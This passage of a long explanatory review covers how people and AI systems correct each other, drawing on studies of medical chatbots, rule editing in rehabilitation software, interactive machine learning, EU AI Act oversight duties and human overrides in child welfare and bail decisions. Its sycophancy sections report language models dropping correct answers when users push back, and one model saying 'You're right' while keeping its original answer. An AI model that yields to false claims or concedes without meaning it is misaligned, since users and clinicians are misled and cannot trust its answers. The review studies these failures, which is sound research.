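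Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so people were not good at picking out the right suggestions. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

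Some users steered a conversation away from a model's mistake, and one withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. None had medical training, so laypeople can sometimes correct a medical model. But a person can't tell a model that it has missed a symptom if they don't know the symptom is important. Doctors ask questions to find such symptoms. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the physicians asked fewer questions.

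The models in Bean and colleagues' study date from 2024. Current models know more medicine, but they may not learn more from a conversation with a patient, and tests without real users are a poor guide to whether they do. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) adds that newer models' scores depend on the question format when the models are tested alone.

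### Giving up a right answer

Models often give way when a user objects to their answer, even if the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 200 engineering problems about the forces in a truss, a framework of bars like those in a bridge. Each model first solved the problems itself. It then saw a student's correct solution, with a message in which the student insisted that the solution was wrong and that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result.

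On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The best models almost always confirmed the work, but a model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it would do so.

An answer key is normally good evidence, so some doubt was reasonable, but the models could have checked the forces by calculation. The study also didn't ask the models a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault. When students asked only whether their flawed work was correct, every model found at least 90.4% of the errors.

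Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions with five models whose weights are public. In half the trials, the user made a false claim along with the question, and the model endorsed it 2.53% of the time. In the other half, the user made the claim as an objection after the model had answered. Models that had answered correctly switched to the false claim 6.99% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.41% to 14.12%. The model with the lowest rate, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded all the models' answers, including its own, although its grades agreed closely with those of human raters in a sample.

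Users who claimed to be physicians had 2.62 times the odds laypeople had of getting a model to change a right answer. Citing fake sources made objections less effective, with those that cited several invented guidelines succeeding 5.67% of the time, compared with 8.69% for objections without evidence. This may be because, in their written reasoning, the models examined a cited source more closely after giving an answer, whereas an objection without evidence tended to make them re-examine their own answer.

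This pattern is awkward for a system that accepts corrections from clinicians, because a physician who simply insists has more influence than one who offers something to check. But the user's claim was false in every trial, so a model that always ignored the user would have scored perfectly, even though real physicians are usually better informed than laypeople.

The tendency of AI models to drop an answer when a user objects seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer after an objection, while every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained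 models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. A model's initial confidence therefore does little to stop it from giving up a correct answer when a user suggests a specific wrong one.

### Correcting a wrong answer

A model that never changed its answer would pass all these tests, but users could not correct it. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how four small open models responded when a user objected to both right and wrong answers. After each multiple-choice answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving its final answer.

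| Model, questions and reply | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general exam, long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam, short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam, long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
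| OLMo-2 7B, school science, long | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the Qwen models had room to reason, they corrected many more of their mistakes, and the objection improved their overall accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) instead found that objections without content led models to abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. Reply length might explain the conflicting results, but so might differences in models or questions.

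Lee gives a simple rule for when objections help. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

which is positive when *a* is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%. A model with the same habits that was right 95% of the time would lose almost 11 points if users questioned everything, because it would have so few mistakes to correct.

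Users dispute only some answers, so for a real system *a* should be the model's accuracy on those answers. If a clinician objects mainly when she knows something the model lacks, perhaps only half of the disputed answers are right. At Qwen3-4B's rates, her objections would raise accuracy on those cases by about 15 points. The same willingness to reconsider can therefore help some users and harm others, depending on how well they choose their objections.

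The table also shows that Qwen3-4B, even with long replies, still had the wrong answer 57% of the time after the user had rightly questioned it. These users gave no reason for objecting, whereas a clinician would usually mention a symptom or a test result. A fair test would include a true and relevant fact in the objection and measure how often the model still kept its wrong answer.

Attempts to stop models from giving in to users can also make them harder to correct. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that the model no longer abandoned right answers, at least when it had to answer without reasoning. But the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an instruction to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven became significantly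 more likely to treat users coldly or paternalistically.

A model can concede that a user's correction is right without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B began about 80% of its replies on the general exam with a concession such as "You're right", but it often kept its original answer.

### Where the correction is stored

Suppose the clinician tells a language model that the clinic's oxygen monitor reads two points too high, and the model adjusts its advice. Whether it also accounts for the error with the next patient depends on where the system stores that information.

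| Where the correction is | What it affects | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | Later replies in the same conversation | The user starts a new conversation, or this one outgrows the amount of text the model can use |
| In saved memory or standing instructions | Later conversations in which the software adds the saved text | Someone deletes the text, or the software fails to retrieve it |
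| In the model's weights | Every conversation with that version of the model | Further training weakens it, or a new model replaces the old one |

A model may also abandon a correction that exists only in the conversation when it meets the next objection. In the experiments above, models dropped right answers that they had reached themselves, and there is no obvious reason why they would be more likely to keep one that a user had supplied.

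Saved text lasts longer, but the model can still depart from it. Ping and colleagues tested something close to a saved correction by putting the verified answer in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. Models that had answered correctly still switched to the user's false claim in 6.30% of trials, compared with 7.80% without the verified answer. This comparison probably understates the benefit, because the verified answer also helped models get difficult questions right at first, so more of those questions entered the count. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of switching were 2.30 times as high without the verified answer.

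General instructions have had mixed results. The accuracy instruction in *FIGS* changed the behaviour of all eight models, but telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference in Lee's study. A clinic that saves a correction as an instruction should therefore test whether the model follows it, including after a user objects.

Training a correction into the weights has the widest reach. Yao and colleagues found the tendency to give way in every assistant version they tested, which shows how widely training can spread a habit that nobody intended. Lee cites earlier work that reduced this tendency by training on artificial examples. These studies concern general habits, so they are only indirect evidence about training in a single fact, such as the monitor's error. Saved text has a practical advantage for that fact because the clinic can read it, and delete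 it when someone repairs the monitor.

### Finding the cause before changing anything

A user's objection often doesn't reveal what the system got wrong. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, give the example of an app that recommends a run and a user who replies, "I don't want to go running because it is raining". This reply could have several explanations, each calling for a different change. The app may have lacked data about the rain. It may have had that data but no record that this user prefers to avoid running in the rain. Or the user may never want to run in the rain at all.

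Wolff and colleagues propose a dialogue that finds the cause first. The app stores facts, rules about what normally follows from them, and an order of preference among the possible results. When the user rejects a recommendation, the app states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind it, and the user picks out the part that is wrong. What happens next depends on where that part came from:

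- If it follows from facts that the app treats as certain, the app shows those facts and the user removes the wrong one.
- If it was an assumption, the app asks what the user would want instead. When the alternative was possible but ranked lower, the app shows the ranking and the user changes it.
- If the app has no rule that leads to the alternative, it asks when the alternative should apply and adds a rule.
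- If a rule exists but something blocked it, the app shows the missing condition or the conflicting information, and the user can correct that or trace it further back.

In the clinic, the same questions would show whether a disagreement comes from a wrong breathing rate, a missing rule about older patients, or different views on how much risk to accept. The first two are among the sources of a knowledge gap described at the start, and the third is a difference in objectives.

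Wolff and colleagues haven't tested the dialogue with users. They also leave open how to protect knowledge that users shouldn't change, and how to tell a permanent change from a temporary exception. Their app can show exactly which facts and rules produced its advice. A language model can write an equally clear account of its reasons, but that account may not describe what produced the answer, so correcting it may have no effect.

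Sometimes the user misreads an explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decisions on credit-limit applications. When an explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know, participants often made a plausible guess. For example, a curve showed how the prediction changed with one fact, and some participants thought it showed how important that fact was. More explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct the mistake.

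The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't show, and why, before offering one that answers the question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. The study tested how well people understood explanations and did not test corrections, but a user who misreads an explanation may well try to fix a fault that the model doesn't have.

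### What an adviser should ask before it accepts a correction

Suppose the software estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia at 20% and the clinician types, "That's too low." The software should check five things before changing its estimate.

1. *What has she observed?* "She is breathing 28 times a minute" gives the model something to use. "I'm a physician and I'm sure" doesn't, although it may be a good reason to ask more. As with the coin, it also helps to know how much evidence lies behind her view.
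2. *Has the model already used that observation?* If the breathing rate is in the chart and the estimate reflects it, raising the risk again would count it twice.
3. *Which part of the advice does she think is wrong?* It could be a measurement, a rule, the meaning of a term or the level of risk at which to treat. If she objects to something in the explanation, the software should check that she has read it as intended.
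4. *What else might matter that neither has mentioned?* The chatbot users left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones were important, and the clinician and the pharmacy software agreed on 50% because neither volunteered the decisive fact.
5. *Which patients does the correction apply to, and for how long?* A miscounted breath rate concerns one patient, a faulty monitor concerns everyone until its repair, and a rule about older patients may be permanent.

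The software should then work through the case again with the new information and enough room to reason, and show the old estimate, the new one and the fact that changed it. If she has offered no new information and a second look finds no mistake, the software should keep its estimate and record the disagreement. She can still override it. A correction meant to apply after the conversation ends needs further checks before it affects other patients.

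## Stopping corrections that do harm

Sometimes a correction does harm because the clinician is wrong. A correction can also be right about one patient and still make the software worse, because other patients differ or because the software already had the information the correction was based on.

### A fix that suits one patient

In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo built a system for stroke rehabilitation that warns health professionals when a model may be wrong, lets them edit its output with rules, and previews the effect of each edit. A patient raises a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and an assessor grades the video for range of motion and compensation. Range of motion is how far the hand gets toward the mouth. Compensation is the use of other movements, such as leaning the trunk, to make up for a weak arm. A small neural network gives the same grades from measurements of the patient's joints.

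The system also has a table of simple rules. Each rule uses one measurement, such as the distance between wrist and head, and two cut-offs that divide it into three grades. When the three best rules contradict the network's output, the screen shows the conflict.

Lee and Teo compared contradiction by the rules with other warnings of network error, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This score is high when a warning flags most of the network's errors and few of its right answers, and a perfect warning scores 1. Contradiction by the rules scored 0.64, disagreement among three separately trained copies of the network scored 0.52, and the network's own uncertainty scored between 0.46 and 0.49. One likely reason the rules did better is that copies of a network tend to make the same mistakes, while a rule based on one measurement fails on different patients.

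Nine therapists with stroke experience and 12 other health workers and students graded videos, first alone and then with the AI. Each made 14 decisions with ordinary AI help (an answer, a confidence score and an explanation) and 14 with the warnings added. The AI was right in about ten of each set of 14.

| | Ordinary AI help | Warnings added |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.69% | 67.86% |
| AI alone | 70.76% | 73.00% |
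| People with the AI | 69.71% | 82.02% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 58.39% | 37.86% |
| Right AI answers rejected | 11.91% | 4.76% |

The paper's headline gain of 14.16% is in percentage points. People working alone were 67.86% accurate, and the same people were 82.02% accurate with the AI and the warnings. Adding the warnings to ordinary AI help raised accuracy by 12.31 points. With the warnings, people and the AI together were also nine points more accurate than the AI alone, which is complementarity.

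Part of this gain may have come from the table serving as a second, more accurate source of advice. The rules' published score was 0.91, while the network's was about 0.82. The rules' score is probably too high, because Lee and Teo chose the rules by how well they did on held-out cases. A group that saw the rules without the network would have shown how much the rules contributed.

In the second part of the study, participants chose rules and moved cut-offs for particular patients. The system combined the output of the edited rules with that of the network, which didn't change. Before committing to an edit, participants always saw a forecast of how it would change performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of patients before and after the edit. The map placed patients close together if the network represented them similarly.

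| Change in performance (percentage points) | Forecast only | Forecast and map |
|---|---|---|
| Edits used for the patient they were written for | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Edits applied across patients | +2.38 | −5.05 |

These figures are also percentage points, since Lee and Teo define each as performance after the update minus performance before it. An average gain of 36.38 points is possible only if performance started at an average of 63.62% or lower, far below the network's usual 82%. The gains must therefore come largely from patients on whom the network performed badly, which fits the design, since participants edited cases where the AI was wrong or they disagreed with it. Gains for typical patients would be smaller.

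The map helped people fit their edits to one patient, but those edits did harm when applied to others. At best, retraining the network on everyone's corrected grades improved range of motion by 1.99 points and worsened compensation by 14.92. Lee and Teo point out that compensation needs patient-specific assessment. With the forecast alone, however, the therapists' edits improved performance across patients by 5.58 points, while the novices' edits made no difference.

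A sign of a harmful correction is that results improve on the edited cases but worsen elsewhere. In the CoExplain experiment, editing raised accuracy in one population and lowered it in the other. A single average can hide this loss. As a safeguard, an edit should apply only to the kind of patient that prompted it until tests on other patients support wider use.

### Chasing the score on the screen

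Previews can also cause a problem if users keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with 25 people who had experience or training in machine learning. Each participant improved a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The system showed 56 words one at a time, with the model's score with and without each word, and the participant decided whether the model should keep using it.

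The researchers trained the model on 400 reviews, calculated the displayed scores on 100 separate development reviews, and ran the final test on 2,500 reviews that played no part in the editing. The score was F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive reviews it finds.

The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test reviews. The fall was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that editing did harm. However, the improvement participants saw on their screens did not carry over to the test reviews.

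With only 100 development reviews, removing a word may change the answers to just two or three of them, often by luck. Someone who keeps the better-scoring version each time therefore ends up with a score that is partly luck. Participants' own sense of which words express a feeling also influenced their decisions about three times as much as the displayed score did. They removed half of the 56 words that the system had selected as the most informative in the training reviews.

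Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different data, models and editing strategies. On average, editing helped slightly when the model had 500 examples for training and development, and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. A user has less to add to a model that has already seen plenty of data. This fits the experiment with hockey and baseball emails, where users' choice of words greatly improved a model that had learned from only 16 emails.

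A team can check whether users' edits fit only the cases they were shown by comparing the score on those cases with the score on cases users never see. If only the first score improves, the edits are overfitting. To prevent this, the team can keep the final test cases out of the preview and use them only once. If the team tests, adjusts the rule and tests again on the same cases, those cases have become development data. Lee and Teo don't say whether they used separate cases for their performance forecast and their final scores, so some of the 36-point gain could come from overfitting.

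### Counting the same data twice

Suppose the clinic's software has found in its records that patients with night sweats often have pneumonia. It displays an 80% chance that night sweats are useful for predicting pneumonia and asks the clinician for her own estimate. She has no experience with this, finds 80% reasonable and enters 80%. If the software treats her reply as new evidence, its confidence will increase even though her reply adds no information.

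The software makes a mistake similar to that of the radiologists described earlier when it treats the clinician's reply as independent evidence. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Counting the reply as new evidence multiplies those odds by four again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose dividing out what the user has already seen:

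user's own contribution = odds in the user's reply / odds shown to the user

The software then multiplies its odds by this contribution instead of by the whole reply. The table shows three possible replies to the displayed 80%.

| Clinician's reply | Her own contribution | Result if the software counts the whole reply | Result after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 (nothing new) | 94% | 80% |
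| 90% | 2.25 (evidence for) | 97% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.375 (evidence against) | 86% | 60% |

In the last row, the clinician thinks the software's figure is too high, but counting her whole reply raises it further. If there were only one question, the software could adopt her figure. But a real model has many linked estimates, and recalculating them together requires her separate contribution.

Daee and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. The model used 824 words and phrases but had only 500 reviews to learn from, so users' knowledge could improve it. They recruited 48 people and analysed the replies of 45, who used sliders to rate how relevant 70 of the words and phrases were. The sliders started at the model's estimates for 22 people and at zero for the other 23.

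Without feedback, the model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Using the first group's replies directly reduced it to 1.744, and dividing out the displayed estimates reduced it to 1.705. This correction increased the benefit of the feedback by about 40% and helped for all 22 people. Replies from people who hadn't seen the estimates reduced the error to 1.749.

The method may do more than remove double counting. Ten of the 22 people said they hadn't paid much attention to the displayed estimates, yet the correction improved their results too. The estimates may have influenced them without their noticing, but the correction also makes many replies count for less, which could help if people tend to overstate how relevant words are. Applying the same correction to the group that saw no estimates would have tested this, because those people had nothing to double count.

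The formula also assumes that people combine the model's estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule, which the radiologists did not do. A simpler safeguard is to ask for the user's view before showing the model's estimate. If replies move towards the estimate when users see it first, the system is probably getting some of its own information back. If users must see the estimate to correct it, the software should at least record what was on the screen when they replied.

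### When the confident user is wrong

Even people who correct a model carefully can introduce more errors than they remove. In the bird experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people were more likely to change a wrong concept (33%) than a right one (5%), but a good model has far more right concepts than wrong ones. If a model got 900 of 1,000 concepts right, people making changes at those rates would fix 33 errors and create 45. They would fix more errors than they created only if the model got less than about 87% of its concepts right.

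These people were not bird experts, and some may have changed a concept only to see what would happen. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, experts used such edits about equally to correct errors and to adjust features, and they edited less as they came to understand the model. A system that learns from every click would treat these experiments as corrections, so it should offer separate buttons for trying a change and submitting it.

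A user's inaction can be just as misleading when the system treats it as agreement. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson had 18 volunteers label pictures of cats and dogs while a model learned from their answers. The volunteers had four seconds per screen, whether it showed one picture or nine. Once the model had learned enough, it preselected a label for each picture, and the system recorded any label a volunteer left unchanged as confirmed. With nine pictures, volunteers couldn't check them all, so the model learned from its own unchecked guesses.

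As the number of pictures grew, the models fell further behind simulations in which every label was right. Showing volunteers only the pictures the model was unsure about helped when there were many pictures. This removed 38% of the pictures on average, and the model was right about 85% of those removed and 64% of those shown. A busy clinic could likewise ask about fewer cases, and should never treat a missing response as agreement.

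How much harm a wrong correction does depends on the model. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bird classifiers on concept labels with different proportions of random errors, then deliberately made wrong corrections. A few wrong corrections did little harm to models trained on accurate labels, but much more to those trained on faulty ones.

Accurate corrections also had limits. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the model trained on correct labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but a model trained with 40% of its concept labels reversed reached only 53.1%, because its final step had learned the wrong link between concepts and species. If accurate corrections to individual cases don't improve the answers, the team should look for a fault in the model itself. Park and colleagues suggest directing users to the concepts the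 model is least certain about, since these are often the ones faulty labels have damaged most.

### Learning when to ask

The income experiment described earlier estimated whether the person or the model was more likely to be right about each case. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar comparison into the model. For each concept, and for the final answer, the model can either answer or pass the question to a person.

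The method charges one point for each mistake, whoever makes it, and an extra cost, λ, for each question to the person. Suppose the model has a chance m of being right about a concept and the person has a chance h. The expected cost is 1 − m if the model answers and λ + 1 − h if the person does. The model should therefore ask when

h − m > λ

For example, suppose λ is 0.1. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about fluid in the lung and the clinician has an 85% chance, asking her is worthwhile. If their chances are 88% and 90%, the 2-point improvement is too small to justify interrupting her. The system has to learn these chances from past cases that include both the clinician's answer and the correct one.

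Pugnana and colleagues tested the method with recorded and simulated human answers. On a set of everyday photographs, the concepts were too coarse to separate some classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking, the system got 98.4% of the final answers right and passed about 18% of them to a person. As the penalty rose, it asked less, and accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as that of a model that never asks.

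Handing concepts over to simulated people brought no advantage on bird photographs, where those people made mistakes about the concepts. The method can avoid asking people who are likely to be wrong, but it can't make up for knowledge that both the people and the model lack.

It also covers only when to ask for a correction, whereas clinicians often volunteer them. A team could adapt the comparison by letting a volunteered correction change later answers only if the clinician's past record on that concept is better than the model's. Language models that accept a correction whenever a user insists lack this check. Clinicians should still be able to override the software, because a past record can't reflect what they have just noticed about a patient. The system should save these corrections for testing.

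### Releasing one rule change

Suppose one company runs the walk-in clinic, a student health centre and a nursing home, and all three use the software that diagnoses pneumonia from breathing rate alone. A doctor at the student health centre has seen it miss pneumonia in several feverish students, and proposes adding the fever line from the earlier example, which diagnoses pneumonia at 38 °C or above.

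The team first records the reason. The doctor writes that young adults with pneumonia nearly always have a fever, cites a textbook and the missed students as evidence, and says she expects the line to catch more cases like theirs. She also notes whether she had seen the software's own statistics on fever before proposing the line, because if she had, they can't count as separate support for it.

Next, the team tests the line on patients from all three sites who played no part in suggesting it. The counts here are invented.

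| Site | Patients tested | Errors fixed | Errors caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student health centre | 200 | 12 | 0 |
| Walk-in clinic | 200 | 4 | 9 |
| Nursing home | 200 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 600 | 16 | 30 |

A test at the student health centre alone would have shown that the line fixes 12 errors and causes none, but at the other two sites it causes 30 and fixes only four.

The total isn't enough to judge the new line, because the errors are of different types. The line can only add diagnoses of pneumonia, so each error it fixes is a missed pneumonia and each error it causes is a false alarm. If the company considers a missed pneumonia twice as bad as a false alarm, the 16 pneumonias caught slightly outweigh the 30 false alarms. But the nursing home would get 21 false alarms and no benefit, so the line would do harm there however much weight the company gives to missed cases. The team should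 therefore decide what it will accept at each site before it sees the results.

The recorded reason for the line concerns young adults, so the team restricts it to patients under 65. At the walk-in clinic, all four patients the line helped were under 65, but only one of the nine false alarms involved a patient that young. Nobody at the nursing home is under 65, so the line no longer applies there. The restricted line fixes 16 errors and causes one. Restricting it to the student health centre instead would have fixed only 12, because it would have excluded the four patients it helped at the walk-in clinic.

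The team chose the age limit after seeing these results, so it tests the restricted line on 600 new patients. In this test, the line fixes 13 errors and causes three, which is a fairer estimate of its effect. Small groups need particular care. If only 20 of the patients were pregnant and the line caused no errors among them, the true rate of such errors in that group could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

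The preview should list every patient whose answer would change, not only the ones who prompted the edit. The second test has 16 such patients, few enough for the doctor to read through. She may notice that all three false alarms were for patients with flu and want to add an exception. That exception would be a new edit, which the team would need to test on new patients.

In the trial, the software first calculates the new answer in the background while clinicians still see the old one. To compare the two versions, the team needs outcomes only for patients whose old and new answers differ, about 16 in every 600. The clinic should scan those patients promptly, because most of them may have a pneumonia that the current rule misses.

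If the results hold up, the student health centre starts showing clinicians the new answers. The team then measures the clinicians' final decisions as well as the software's accuracy, because software that uses the same rule as a clinician is less likely to catch her mistakes. The team also decides in advance when to pause the trial, for example if more than a third of the added diagnoses are wrong.

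Finally, the team keeps a way to undo its edits. RuleEdit makes this easy because its edits sit in a separate layer of rules over an unchanged network, so removing an edit restores the earlier answers. If the team had instead trained the change into the network, it would have to restore a saved copy and would lose any later improvements. Even with separate rules, later edits tested while the fever line was active may behave differently without it, so the team should retest them before removing the line.

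## Organising human oversight of decision rules

A company with several clinics can't investigate every disagreement as closely as it tested the fever line. It has to decide who looks for problems, who may act on them and what they write down.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its framework divides this work among several people. For example, a radiologist corrects one report, a designer watches for declining performance across many reports, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. For decision rules, it helps to divide the work by the knowledge gaps each part can reveal.

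| Work | Gaps it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing single decisions | Evidence about this patient that the software lacks, wrong inputs | Errors that are rare for any one clinician |
| Monitoring the system | Patients unlike those the software learned from, differences in skill | Anything that nobody records |
| Setting or changing rules | Different meanings for the same term, and differences in objectives that look like knowledge gaps | Whether the rule works in practice |

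A clinician who sees one missed pneumonia a year may not think it important, while monthly figures for all the clinics would show a pattern. But those figures can't show that the patients had blue lips if nobody recorded it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

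- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

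Article 14 gives overseers explicit powers over single outputs and over the whole system, but not over its rules. An overseer could override the same mistake every week, and this article would not require anyone to correct it.

Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. People can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice, so a training certificate is weak evidence of effective oversight. A better test would be to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch.

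The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow its instructions for use, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. Article 26 doesn't specify how many overrides should trigger a review.

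As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set these dates:

| Date | Systems that Articles 14 and 26 cover from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
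| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, if the Act doesn't already cover them |

Other systems already in use before the Act's date for them come under it only if their design changes significantly after that date. A clinic with older software should therefore find out whether a planned rule change would count as significant. Since February 2025, organisations have also had a separate duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. They originally had to ensure that knowledge, but the amendment now requires them only to take measures to support it.

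### When discretion caught a fault

The strongest argument for oversight is that people can see circumstances missing from the data, object to a rule that doesn't suit a case, and take responsibility for the decision. They can also limit the damage when software breaks.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how child-welfare call workers responded when a tool gave them wrong risk scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be taken from home or that someone would report the family again. Call workers decided whether to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call in the tool's highest-risk group. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some scores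 wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Call workers investigated 66% of calls the tool labelled as highest-risk, but only 57% of those it had labelled that way by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had picked out families who needed help.

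These figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault, because workers who judged each call partly on its merits would have produced the same pattern without suspecting the score. The workers still investigated most of the families with a mistaken label, but their independent judgement protected some children whom the faulty score would have missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well.

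### When overrides made decisions worse

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* argues that such policies rely on abilities people lack. If people can't reliably recognise an algorithm's mistakes, requiring them to do so won't make the algorithm safe, and may give officials a reason to approve one they should have rejected. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's paper when they warn that oversight can create an illusion of control.

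Bail decisions provide strong evidence for this view. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have done so, the judge's overrides added two such cases.

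Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants and released different shares of them. The researchers used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

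The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and in similar cases. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The groups didn't differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

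### Why the results differ

The hotline study tested whether people would follow a faulty score, while the bail study compared people's decisions with those of a working algorithm to see if people could do better. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test whether the call workers would have done better than the corrected score, and the workers might not have. The call workers also had another source for the facts the tool had got wrong. The judges had extra information too, but most of them used it badly.

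Discretion can therefore act as insurance against software failure. Suppose overrides lower accuracy by 2 points when the software works and raise it by 10 when it is broken. They raise accuracy overall if the software is broken more than 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%, of the time. Few organisations would tolerate software that fails so often, and automatic checks for missing or implausible inputs could catch many faults sooner. With such checks in place, the case for overrides depends mainly on whether people have useful information about individual cases, as the best judges did.

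### Holding people responsible

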